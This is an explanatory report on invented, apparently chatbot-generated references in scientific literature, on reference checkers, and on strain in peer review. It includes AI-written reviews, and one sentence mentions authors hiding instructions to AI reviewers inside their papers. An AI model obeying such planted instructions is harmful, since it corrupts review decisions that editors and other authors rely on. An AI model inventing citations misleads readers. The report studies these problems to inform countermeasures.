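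### How an invented reference reaches print

*GhostCite* analyses survey answers from 94 researchers, 41.5% of whom copy references in BibTeX, a common file format, without checking them. Some authors may have read every paper they cite and used a chatbot only to format the list, unaware that it had reworded titles or changed DOIs.

Checking references can also mislead authors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar listed as a 2024 conference publication. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work merely because other papers cite it, so an author who looks up an invented reference may find it listed and believe it is real.

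Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Each paper had three to five expert reviewers. Checking 50 references at two minutes each would take a reviewer 100 minutes. In the *GhostCite* survey, 44.4% of researchers said they would take no action if they found a suspicious reference.

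Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of invented references. The publisher Frontiers said that its software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of these problems turn out to be harmless. About 1,000 submissions to the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR had flagged references, and the conference rejected those in which it confirmed an invented one.

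These figures are for submissions, and published papers have fewer invented references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, said that the tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in publications. This suggests that publishers catch many of them before publication.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It compared 2,241 preprints with untraceable references from the biology server bioRxiv with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. But the comparison included only preprints that journals had accepted, so journals may still reject many manuscripts with invented references, even if they rarely remove such references from the ones they publish.

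### The Lancet audit

The best-known count appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues examined 2.47 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, and 97.1 million of these had a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each paper.

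The researchers compared each of those 97.1 million references with the PubMed record for its identifier. They set aside mismatches caused by formatting and searched four databases for the titles of the rest. They classified a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained it, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
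| Papers with an invented reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Invented references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 56.9 |

The share of papers with invented references rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and about tenfold by early 2026. The widely reported twelvefold rise, from 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, is in the number of invented references per 10,000 papers, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) makes clear. By early 2026, that number had risen about fourteenfold. It rose faster than the share of affected papers because each affected paper contained more invented references, about 1.6 on average in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

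Invented references were still very rare in this audit, at about one in 24,000, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. In Retraction Watch's report *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz said that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. Other cases look worse. In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented, and the same two authors were behind 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 invented references.

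Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former medical journal editors, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and would otherwise correct it.

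The true number of invented references is probably much higher than 4,046. The method was right about 91% of the time when it classified a reference as fabricated, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. But Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate how many invented references they missed. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could include only those invented references that carried another paper's identifier, perhaps because a publisher's software had matched them wrongly.

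A reader made this point in a comment on Retraction Watch's report and argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the 23% of references that the audit left out. The reader had found at least nine invented references in one materials science paper, including one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". Searching for those two names together turned up more than 300 other suspicious articles.

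### Larger estimates

Zhao and colleagues avoided the need for identifiers by searching for titles. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and looked for each title in two large databases, then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because software has misread the title. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline:

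invented share = share not found now − share not found before

Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of invented references from the rise in untraceable ones. If 1.5% of references were untraceable before and 1.8% are now, the estimate is 0.3%. By August 2025, the estimates were 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues put the total across the four collections at 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued.

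Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 8,140 invented references, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in over three years. The calculation assumes that ordinary search failures stayed constant, so it would count some real works as invented if authors had started citing more obscure ones. It could also miss fakes, because it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several other papers citing it.

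The invented references were spread across many papers. Papers with a few untraceable references became much more common, while those with at least half untraceable increased only slightly. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references, and last authors on affected papers tended to have published less before 2023. This looks more like careless use of chatbots by many people than large-scale fraud by a few.

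Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team worked with the company Grounded AI, whose software screened just over 4,000 2025 publications from five large publishers and ranked them by risk. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that apparently did not exist, 22 had only real references, and 13 were unclear.

Those 65 papers are about 1.6% of the sample. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications of 2025 would contain an invalid reference. Nobody checked the papers outside the top 100 by hand, so the true rate in the sample may be higher. But the five large publishers sampled may not be typical of the rest.

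| Source | Papers | Share with invented references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedicine, 2025 | 0.2% |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | 1.07% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS 2025 | about 1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | about 5%, with two or more each |

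The figures vary partly because the studies use different definitions. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) also count real papers cited with a substantially wrong list of authors. They ran a checker on the accepted papers, whereas Ansari analysed 100 already-known cases. *GhostCite* averages over six years, most of them before the surge. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, uses a stricter rule and counts a reference only if it contains demonstrably made-up details, not if it merely lacks an author or venue.

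Software errors can produce much larger differences. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that could not be traced. But 78.5% of these phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled when it extracted them from PDF files. Only 48 references looked like pure inventions, which is 0.9% of the total. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

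For journals in 2025, an estimate of one or two papers in 100 seems more realistic than the *Lancet* audit's one in 458. *Nature*'s manual check supports the higher estimate. So do Zhao and colleagues, who found that the share of papers with at least one untraceable reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

### Retractions in 2023

The CNRS is also concerned about references to real papers that journals have retracted. It reports 10,000 retractions and 4.5 million articles for 2023, a rate of 0.22%, and other totals give similar rates. Retraction Watch counted more than 13,000 retractions that year, according to The Star's *Flood of ‘junk’* (2024), which would be 0.29% of the CNRS's article total. *An Investigation Showing How Fake Academic Papers Contaminate Scientific Literature* (Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac, 2025) puts annual output at more than 6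 million papers, which would make the CNRS's 10,000 retractions 0.17% of the total.

These percentages mix papers retracted in a given year with papers published that year. Journals often retract a paper years after publishing it, so many of the papers retracted in 2023 were published earlier. Journals also leave many bad papers unretracted. Joelving and colleagues report that 97% of 712 problematic genetics articles remained uncorrected.

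The retraction totals do not separate out cases involving AI, but the share in 2023 was probably small. A paper written with ChatGPT could count among that year's retractions only if it was written, published, investigated and retracted within 13 months of the chatbot's release. Much of that year's peak came from Hindawi, a group of journals owned by the publisher Wiley. Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 compromised Hindawi articles and closed 19 journals.

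More recent retraction figures do not follow the spread of AI either. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* records 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024, and suggests that several mass retractions inflated the 2024 figure. Meanwhile, invented references were becoming much more common. Publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, so hardly any of them could have appeared in retraction totals.

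### The 640,000 articles and the "6 per cent"

The CNRS said that nearly 640,000 articles cite retracted work, and equated this with "6 per cent of unreliable references" among the publications of 2023. These figures are inconsistent. If all 640,000 articles had appeared in 2023, they would be 14% of 4.5 million articles, whereas 6% would be 270,000. The CNRS also switched from articles to references. At about 40 references per article, 6% of all references would be roughly 11 million.

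The 640,000 figure almost certainly covers many years. Cabanac's "Feet of Clay" detector keeps a running total of papers that cite retracted work. Cabanac and his colleagues reported more than 764,000 such papers in early 2025. By February 2026 the total was 1.12 million, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). The CNRS's figure is probably an earlier value of this total, wrongly attributed to a single year. The origin of the 6% is unclear.

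The running total can rise quickly without authors becoming more careless. When a journal retracts a paper cited by 300 others, all 300 join the list, even if their authors cited it in good faith years earlier. The list is also broader than the CNRS implied. According to Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*, it includes papers that cite work under an expression of concern (a journal's warning that an article may be unreliable) or work that Cabanac's other detectors have flagged.

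A better measure of carelessness is the number of papers that cite work after its retraction. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, counted 674 such papers in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024. That is a 21-fold rise, while the biomedical literature grew 2.7-fold. Their share of the literature rose from 0.18% to 1.4% by these counts, although the abstract gives 1.69%. Some of the increase must be because there are many more retracted papers to cite. But a check before publication could have caught these references. Over half of the citing papers are in journals now owned by Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley or Frontiers.

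### A lung-cancer chapter and chain retraction

The Feet of Clay detector compares papers' reference lists with records of retracted and questioned work. It lists every paper with a match, and volunteers can then report these papers on PubPeer. Times Higher Education presents a lung cancer book chapter, published by Springer Nature in November 2025, as an example of the detector's impact.

The chapter cited 64 studies that journals had retracted or marked with an expression of concern. Springer Nature retracted the chapter two months after publication, saying that statements based on those studies were no longer reliable. The authors disagreed with the decision.

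Cabanac wants such re-examination to become routine. Under his proposal, which he calls chain retraction, journals might retract papers that relied on a retracted result. He also wants authors to request these retractions themselves, even if they cited the work in good faith. He told Times Higher Education that a doctoral student who builds on a flawed study could lose three or four years.

Such a loss is plausible. Joelving and colleagues describe two researchers in Detroit, Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, who read in a paper that the molecule SNHG1 interacted with a chemical process they were studying in prostate cancer. They ran a series of experiments and found no interaction. Zielske then noticed that two graphs in the paper, supposedly from different cells, were identical. He reported his suspicions, and the journal retracted the paper for false data.

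### Citing a paper and depending on it

Most papers on Cabanac's list depend less heavily on retracted work. Of the 764,000 that he and his colleagues had found by early 2025, only about 5,000 cited at least five retracted works. One reader of the Times Higher Education article objected that retraction should depend on how a paper uses the cited work, and another asked whether a correction would sometimes be enough.

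Even a high count can mean different things. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Beware* reports that journals have retracted 33 of the 51 works cited in a 2012 paper by Ali Nazari. Nazari wrote 32 of the 33, so the list is a warning about his record, whereas the lung-cancer chapter's list casts doubt on the evidence for its claims.

The effect of a retracted study is easiest to measure in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Suppose three trials of a painkiller have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and found that it reduced pain by 1, 2 and 10 points. The combined estimate is:

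0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.1 points

If a journal retracts the third of the three trials, the estimate falls to 1.4 points, which may be too little to justify prescribing the drug. But if the third trial had also found a reduction of 1.4 points, removing it would leave the estimate almost unchanged. In either case, the meta-analysis would add one paper to the detector's total, so the total doesn't measure how often conclusions would change.

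Reviewing all 1.12 million papers at half an hour each would also take 560,000 hours, or about 350 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing the 5,000 papers with at least five retracted references would take 2,500 hours. It would make sense to start with those, and with meta-analyses and clinical guidelines that use even one retracted trial.

Authors may not often correct citations of retracted papers voluntarily. When researchers emailed authors about 88 articles containing such citations, 44 replied and only 11 took corrective action.

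### How BibCheck works

Anki and Gaillard (2025), in *Extraire de l'information dans la littérature scientifique avec TDM Factory*, explain that BibCheck, the CNRS's tool for authors, looks up each reference in Crossref, a large register of publications and their DOIs, and in Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- **Found:** the reference is in Crossref and the screener does not list it as retracted.
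- **Retracted:** the reference is in Crossref, but the screener lists it as retracted.
- **Not found:** the reference is not in Crossref but does not look AI-generated.
- **To be verified:** the reference is not in Crossref and looks AI-generated.

The first two verdicts are based on records, but the last two require guessing whether the reference looks like a chatbot's work. A well-made fake reference looks just like a real one. Many real works are also missing from Crossref, including arXiv preprints, because arXiv registers their DOIs with another agency. Anki and Gaillard tried BibCheck on a famous AI paper whose reference list has many conference papers and no DOIs, which makes matching harder.

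Other checkers search more databases. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes one that starts with Crossref and turns to Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if it finds no good match. It measures how similar two titles are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed / length of the longer title)

Eight changes in an 80-character title give a similarity of 90%. When the title matches well but the authors do not, the tool lowers its confidence score by half a point for every point the author match is below 100. A title score of 95 and an author score of 60 give 95 − 0.5 × 40 = 75. The tool treats a paper as existing if its score is above 50, but also deducts points for specific problems and warns the user about possible fake authors.

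### A test of five checkers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers, not including BibCheck, on 104 references from three documents in July 2026. They verified each reference by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI or venue to a work that could not be traced.

| Checker | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
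| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In a test, RefChecker missed only one problem but wrongly flagged half of the sound references. Russinovich and colleagues built the tool and used it for their estimate of one in twenty papers. They searched the web again for unresolved references and ignored minor errors, but the test is still a reason to treat their estimate with caution.

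False alarms matter even more outside the test, where problem references are much rarer. Zhao and colleagues' estimate implies that 27 of every 10,000 references in biomedical papers are invented. At the rates in the test, RefChecker would catch 26 of those 27 but wrongly flag about 5,060 real references, so only about one flag in 200 would be right.

The three documents may have been unusually difficult, since the checker that Tay used wrongly flagged only 7 of 100 real references. But even at that rate, the 26 correct flags would come with about 700 false ones. General chatbots are no substitute, since GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of legitimate references, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

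With these error rates, the software is much better suited to helping authors check their own references than to automatic rejection. With 40 real references and a 7% false-alarm rate, an author would have about three to look up by hand, which takes a few minutes. An editor who rejected every flagged manuscript would turn away mostly honest authors. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents per paper. Authors now have more reason to run the software, since arXiv bans them for a year over invented references they failed to check.

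Episciences, a French platform that hosts open-access journals, now checks the references in every new submission against the database of Cabanac's screener, as Magron explains in *Episciences Adopts Problematic Paper Screener as a Tool for Verifying Bibliographic References*. The platform also updates the status of references after publication, in case a journal later retracts a cited paper. A first check of nearly 170,000 references in older manuscripts found 226 in the database, or 0.13%. Most were in the Feet of Clay category, which covers papers that cite questionable work but are not necessarily bad themselves.

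None of these tools checks whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for, so BibCheck would mark the reference as found even if the paper didn't support the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real work are a bigger problem than invented ones.

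## Whether peer review can carry the load

Judging whether a reference supports a claim takes somebody who knows the field. Journals and conferences mostly rely on volunteers for this, and the number of volunteers is probably growing much more slowly than the number of manuscripts.

### The arithmetic of reviewing

The average number of reviews that each reviewer has to write is:

load per reviewer = N(1 − d)rk / R

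N is the number of submissions, d the share that editors desk-reject, r the number of reviewers per paper, k the number of rounds of review, and R the number of available reviewers.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year and desk-rejects 40% of them. The other 600 manuscripts go to two reviewers each for an average of 1.5 rounds, which makes 1,800 reviews. If 600 people are willing to review for the journal, each writes three reviews a year. If submissions double and nothing else changes, each has to write six.

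To keep the load at three, the editors can still send out only 600 manuscripts for review, so they have to desk-reject 1,400 of the 2,000, or 70%. In general, when submissions double, the desk-rejection rate has to rise from d to (1 + d)/2.

| Desk-rejection rate before | Rate needed after submissions double | Desk rejections, starting from 1,000 submissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 52% | 40, then 1,040 |
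| 40% | 70% | 400, then 1,400 |
| 80% | 90% | 800, then 1,800 |

If submissions double, a journal that already rejects most manuscripts without review can keep its reviewers' workload steady by raising that rejection rate modestly, though its editors will have far more to read. A conference that reviews nearly everything would have to start rejecting half its submissions without review.

Machine-learning conferences are in the second position. ICLR (2026) published enough figures after its 2026 conference to fill in the formula. It received 19,525 submissions, desk-rejected 4% of them, and got about four reviews for each of the rest in a single round. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. Submissions for 2027 look set to exceed 60,000, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei's *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The same reviewers would then have to write about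 13 reviews each, or ICLR would have to desk-reject 69% of submissions.

Some of the additional authors can also review, but the pool of reviewers won't grow in proportion. ICLR points out in explaining its 2027 rules that early-career researchers may not yet be able to spot common mistakes in experimental design. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and the organisers expect a much higher share for 2027.

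Peer review already takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 took 184,000 hours to review, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Reviewers spent three-quarters of those hours on papers that the conference rejected.

*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that refused a paper because submissions had risen dramatically and its reviewing capacity had not kept pace. The journal gave no opinion on the paper's quality. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months and was declining more invitations than ever.

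### One paper, several sets of reviewers

The formula counts submissions, and at Dumon's average of 2.6 rejections before acceptance, each published paper is submitted 3.6 times. If every journal sent the paper to two reviewers, it would receive 7.2 reviews, not counting second rounds. If half of the rejections were desk rejections, the total would be 4.6. By Larivière's estimate for 2025, finding those reviewers would take about 17 invitations.

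Desk rejection helps one journal more than it helps reviewers as a whole, because authors can submit the same manuscript to another journal, which may send it out for review. The total reviewing load falls only if authors give up or reach a suitable journal sooner than they would have after a full review.

### How overload could feed on itself

Gross and Bergstrom's *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which overloaded peer review attracts more submissions. *PLOS Biology* published the finished version as Bergstrom and Gross's *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026).

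The basic model has one elite journal with room for a fixed share of a community's papers, and one mega-journal that publishes everything else. Each author has one finished manuscript and a rough idea of how good it is. Reviewers also judge its quality with some error. Trying the elite journal costs the author time and effort, c, and success there brings a reward, v. If a is the chance of acceptance, the author submits when:

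a × v > c

The journal accepts the papers with the highest review scores until it is full.

Suppose acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting, so authors submit whenever their chance is above 20%. Someone whose middling paper has a 10% chance doesn't submit. If reviewers become less accurate, that paper's chance might rise to 25%, while an excellent paper's falls from 90% to 70%. The author of the middling paper now submits, and so do many others with similar papers.

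It is easy to imagine more submissions making reviewers less accurate, which would create a feedback loop. An editor with too many manuscripts must either ask the best reviewers to do more or invite people who know the subject less well. As reviews get worse, more authors take a chance on submitting, and the load rises again.

This becomes a runaway spiral only if each wave of extra submissions attracts at least as many papers as the one before. If 100 extra submissions reduce accuracy enough to attract 40 more, those attract another 16, and so on, the increase levels off at about 167. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the feedback raises the load, but the load still settles at a stable level. After a temporary shock, it returns to normal more slowly than it would without the feedback, which they suggest may be why reviewers' habits have taken so long to recover from the pandemic. They told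 UW News that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse", although they expect more cracks to appear.

Several factors raise the level at which the load settles, including a bigger reward for publishing in elite journals. The 2025 version's appendix proves that making submission less burdensome has the same effect. Language models plausibly do this, for instance by reformatting a manuscript for another journal. More journals also mean more work, because rejected authors have more places to try. Journals that share reviewers tend to desk-reject too little, since each gets the full benefit of a review while reviewer fatigue affects them all.

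The model leaves out the most obvious effect of AI, because it gives every author exactly one paper. It may therefore understate the pressure.

Bergstrom and Gross's most important assumption, that reviewers make more errors as their load grows, is also untested, and they do not measure the size of the effect. The available evidence does not clearly support them. The 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS conferences each had two independent committees judge the same sample of papers, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. This agreement is poor but better than chance, since if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of those the first accepted. Agreement was no worse in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. But the number of reviewers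 had grown too, and both experiments came before ChatGPT, so they do not settle what happens when submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers.

### What could interrupt the loop

Desk rejection helps when a journal has its own reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's calculations, it leaves authors, readers and reviewers better off, as long as editors judge quality reasonably well. Authors stop submitting when they know an editor will probably reject their paper.

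Journals could also skip the second round of review and let editors decide whether a revision is good enough. In the example above, going from 1.5 rounds to one would cut each reviewer's load by a third. If journals passed a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal, reviewers would not have to start again, although an unfair review would do more damage.

Paying reviewers would let journals recruit more of them when submissions rise. In trials, modest payments have sped up reviewing, at least for a while. However, people who now review out of duty might decide the fee isn't worth their time. Bergstrom and Gross also suggest offering large prizes for the best reviews and reducing the career rewards for publishing in elite journals, though no single journal can reduce those rewards alone.

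Asking for more reviews per paper is a laborious way to improve accuracy. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated NeurIPS with eight reviewers per paper instead of three. The chance of acceptance for a paper just below the top 3% rose from 74% to 90%, but the reviewing work nearly tripled.

Arbuzov and colleagues would rather give full reviews to fewer papers. In their proposal, an AI check first removes about 200 of every 1,000 submissions for poor writing or basic errors in reasoning. Researchers who submitted other papers then rank short summaries of the remaining 800, and only the best 300 get three full reviews. This takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of six, and in the simulation it also selects better papers. But they had no data on how accurately people judge such summaries, so they assumed that one ranking was as reliable as one full review. A weak study could also produce an excellent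 summary, especially since an AI drafts it. Authors whose papers are eliminated early get no written comments.

Review has some benefit even in a system that eventually publishes nearly everything, which is how Maurel sees today's journals. In an extreme version of Bergstrom and Gross's model, authors know exactly how good their work is and can resubmit it forever. An elite journal then eventually publishes every paper it receives, and the threat of rejection deters other authors from submitting. This deterrence is useful, but it wastes a great deal of reviewers' time.

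### Reviews written by AI

An overloaded reviewer can ask a chatbot to write the report. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement, including light editing. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector.

The software assigns each review to one of five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. To measure false alarms, Emi ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predates ChatGPT. Of more than 10,000 reviews (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025), it classified none as fully AI-generated and only 12 as AI-edited to any degree.

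Finding no false alarms in 10,000 reviews suggests the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, only about 23 of the 15,899 flagged reviews would be mistakes. The estimate assumes that people wrote reviews in 2025 much as they did in 2022, which may not be quite true if they have picked up phrases from chatbots.

Outside tests give broadly similar results. NeurIPS reports that internal and external audits found false-alarm rates below 0.1%. The detector is more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a test in which the detector caught all 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. When the AI imitated a particular author's style, the detector missed 30 of 297. On this evidence, the 21% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

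ICLR also ran two detectors on every review and alerted the senior reviewers in charge of a paper when both classified one of its reviews as entirely AI-generated. It considers such tools "far from perfect" and did not punish anyone based on a detector's result alone. Its published account does not include the number of reviews the two detectors flagged.

A detector cannot show whether the reviewer read the paper, because someone may have made careful notes and asked a chatbot to turn them into prose. Emi argues that many reviewers also let chatbots judge the papers, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If chatbots had only rephrased people's opinions, the average scores should have been the same. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since generous or hurried reviewers may use AI more. Russo and colleagues likewise found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers'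 scores and chances of acceptance, as Kuhle (2026) notes in *AI-Augmented Research*.

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, took a stricter approach in 2026. It desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of its reviewers had broken its rules on AI (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). That is far fewer reviewers than ICLR's 21% would suggest, but the count includes only those the organisers penalised, and ICML allowed some reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their comments.

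AI can also help reviewers without writing their reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave reviewers AI-generated feedback, which they could use or ignore. They found that reviews became more specific and actionable. This is good evidence that AI can improve the text of a review, but not that the conference accepted better papers as a result.

Some authors have tried to exploit AI reviewing by hiding instructions to the AI in their papers, as Schuhl warned at the CNRS.

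### Finding errors and sharing them

The best argument for AI reviewing is that a model can check every equation in every manuscript without getting tired. Google has offered authors at several conferences a free tool that comments on papers before submission. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments.

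These are authors' own reports, and the ones who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Google also helped to write the announcement. But gaps that take an hour to fix are substantive, and human reviewers might well have missed them, as they missed most of the errors in the experiment Larivière describes. The tool sends its comments privately to the authors, so a false alarm takes some of their time but cannot get the paper rejected.

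The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has gone further. According to its blog, every submission since July 2026 has been due to receive one AI review alongside the human ones. The AI assesses only whether the work is sound, and people still decide whether it is interesting.

Using AI for more of the reviews would make reviewers more likely to miss the same errors than adding human reviewers would. If two people each independently find a quarter of the errors in a paper, together they find about 44%. Two copies of the same model may find the same quarter. Different models are not fully independent either. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one test, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

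Kuhle worked out how shared errors could distort a whole literature. Suppose careful researchers get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and the remaining papers on it all repeat one AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, most papers will still be right as long as fewer than 37.5% of them repeat its answer. If the same AI also reviews the papers and lets through only half of those that disagree with it, that limit drops to about 17%. If it lets through fewer than a quarter, most published papers will be wrong even if nobody used AI to write them.

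In this deliberately simple model, the AI reviewer is no more likely to accept a dissenting paper that is right than one that is wrong. That is too pessimistic for a proof that a computer can check, but more realistic for a judgement about which experiments are convincing. Human reviewers also resist unwelcome findings, but they don't all have the same prejudices.

Confidentiality is a more practical objection. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it. Under ICLR's rules, having AI write an entire review may breach confidentiality, even though ICLR posts its submissions online. The risk is greater at journals that keep manuscripts secret, though running their own AI tools would reduce it.

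Emi reports the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. An editor who skips that step saves time but leaves the judgment to the AI. Bergstrom and Gross share this worry and add that reviews are a conversation through which researchers improve their work and learn from each other.

### A return to reputation

If readers cannot check a paper, they may decide whether to believe it by looking at who wrote it. Kuhle models this choice. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. An author's reputation is the probability that their paper is correct. If using a correct result is worth 1 and using a wrong one costs 2, readers behave as follows:

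| Cost of checking a paper | Ignore it if reputation is below | Trust it unchecked if reputation is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 70% |

As more papers compete for the same readers, readers have less time for each one, so the cost of checking a paper rises. A newcomer with a reputation of 50% gets a proper reading in the first two rows but not in the third. An established author with a reputation of 75% escapes checking in the third row. Once the cost reaches two-thirds, readers check nothing.

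AI could also have the opposite effect. If it makes checking papers easier by more than it makes writing them easier, readers can go back to examining newcomers' work and stop taking famous authors on trust. The strongest argument for AI reviewing is that screening tools might help unknown authors more than anyone else.

Reputation already had a large effect on reviewers before the current surge. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers sent out the same paper but varied the authors listed. With a Nobel laureate as the only named author, 23% of reviewers wanted to turn the paper down. That share rose to 48% when reviewers saw no name, and to 65% when they saw only the name of a junior co-author. Anonymous review protects newcomers from some of this bias, but TMLR plans to relax its anonymity rules from January 2027 so that authors can submit public tools and other ambitious work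 along with their papers. That may encourage better projects, but it will also make it easier for reviewers to judge papers by their authors' names.

### Asking authors about their own papers

An editor can also ask whether authors understand what they submitted. Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried this in August 2026. Over two weeks, he informally picked ten TMLR submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk to him.

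One author withdrew, one was too busy, and one did not turn up, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Shah met authors from the other seven papers, including students, a university teacher and independent researchers. He asked basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract, and more technical ones about the theory and experiments. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. TMLR rejected all ten papers.

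The results are weak evidence about submissions in general, because Shah chose papers that already looked bad. He also had no comparison group. Someone who co-wrote a good paper might struggle to explain a technical detail that a colleague had worked on, although most of the papers Shah chose had only one author. But failing to explain the symbols in one's own paper is hard to excuse, and a reviewer who saw only a fluent manuscript would not have known that the author couldn't explain them.

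TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, some authors will have to go through an automated interview before their submissions receive full review. An author who did the work should lose little time, while someone with 20 generated manuscripts would have to study each one they were asked about. The weak point is that authors could try to get their interview answers from a chatbot too.

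## Limits on submissions, disclosure rules and bans

Most journals, conferences and preprint servers don't interview authors, but since late 2025 many have adopted simpler rules. Some limit how many papers a person can submit, some require authors to declare their use of AI, and arXiv now bans people who submit AI text they plainly never checked.

### arXiv's restrictions

Volunteers check that each paper sent to arXiv belongs in its category and meets basic scholarly standards. Cutts says there are about 300 volunteers, or one for roughly every 135 submissions in September 2026. Boboris says that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers.

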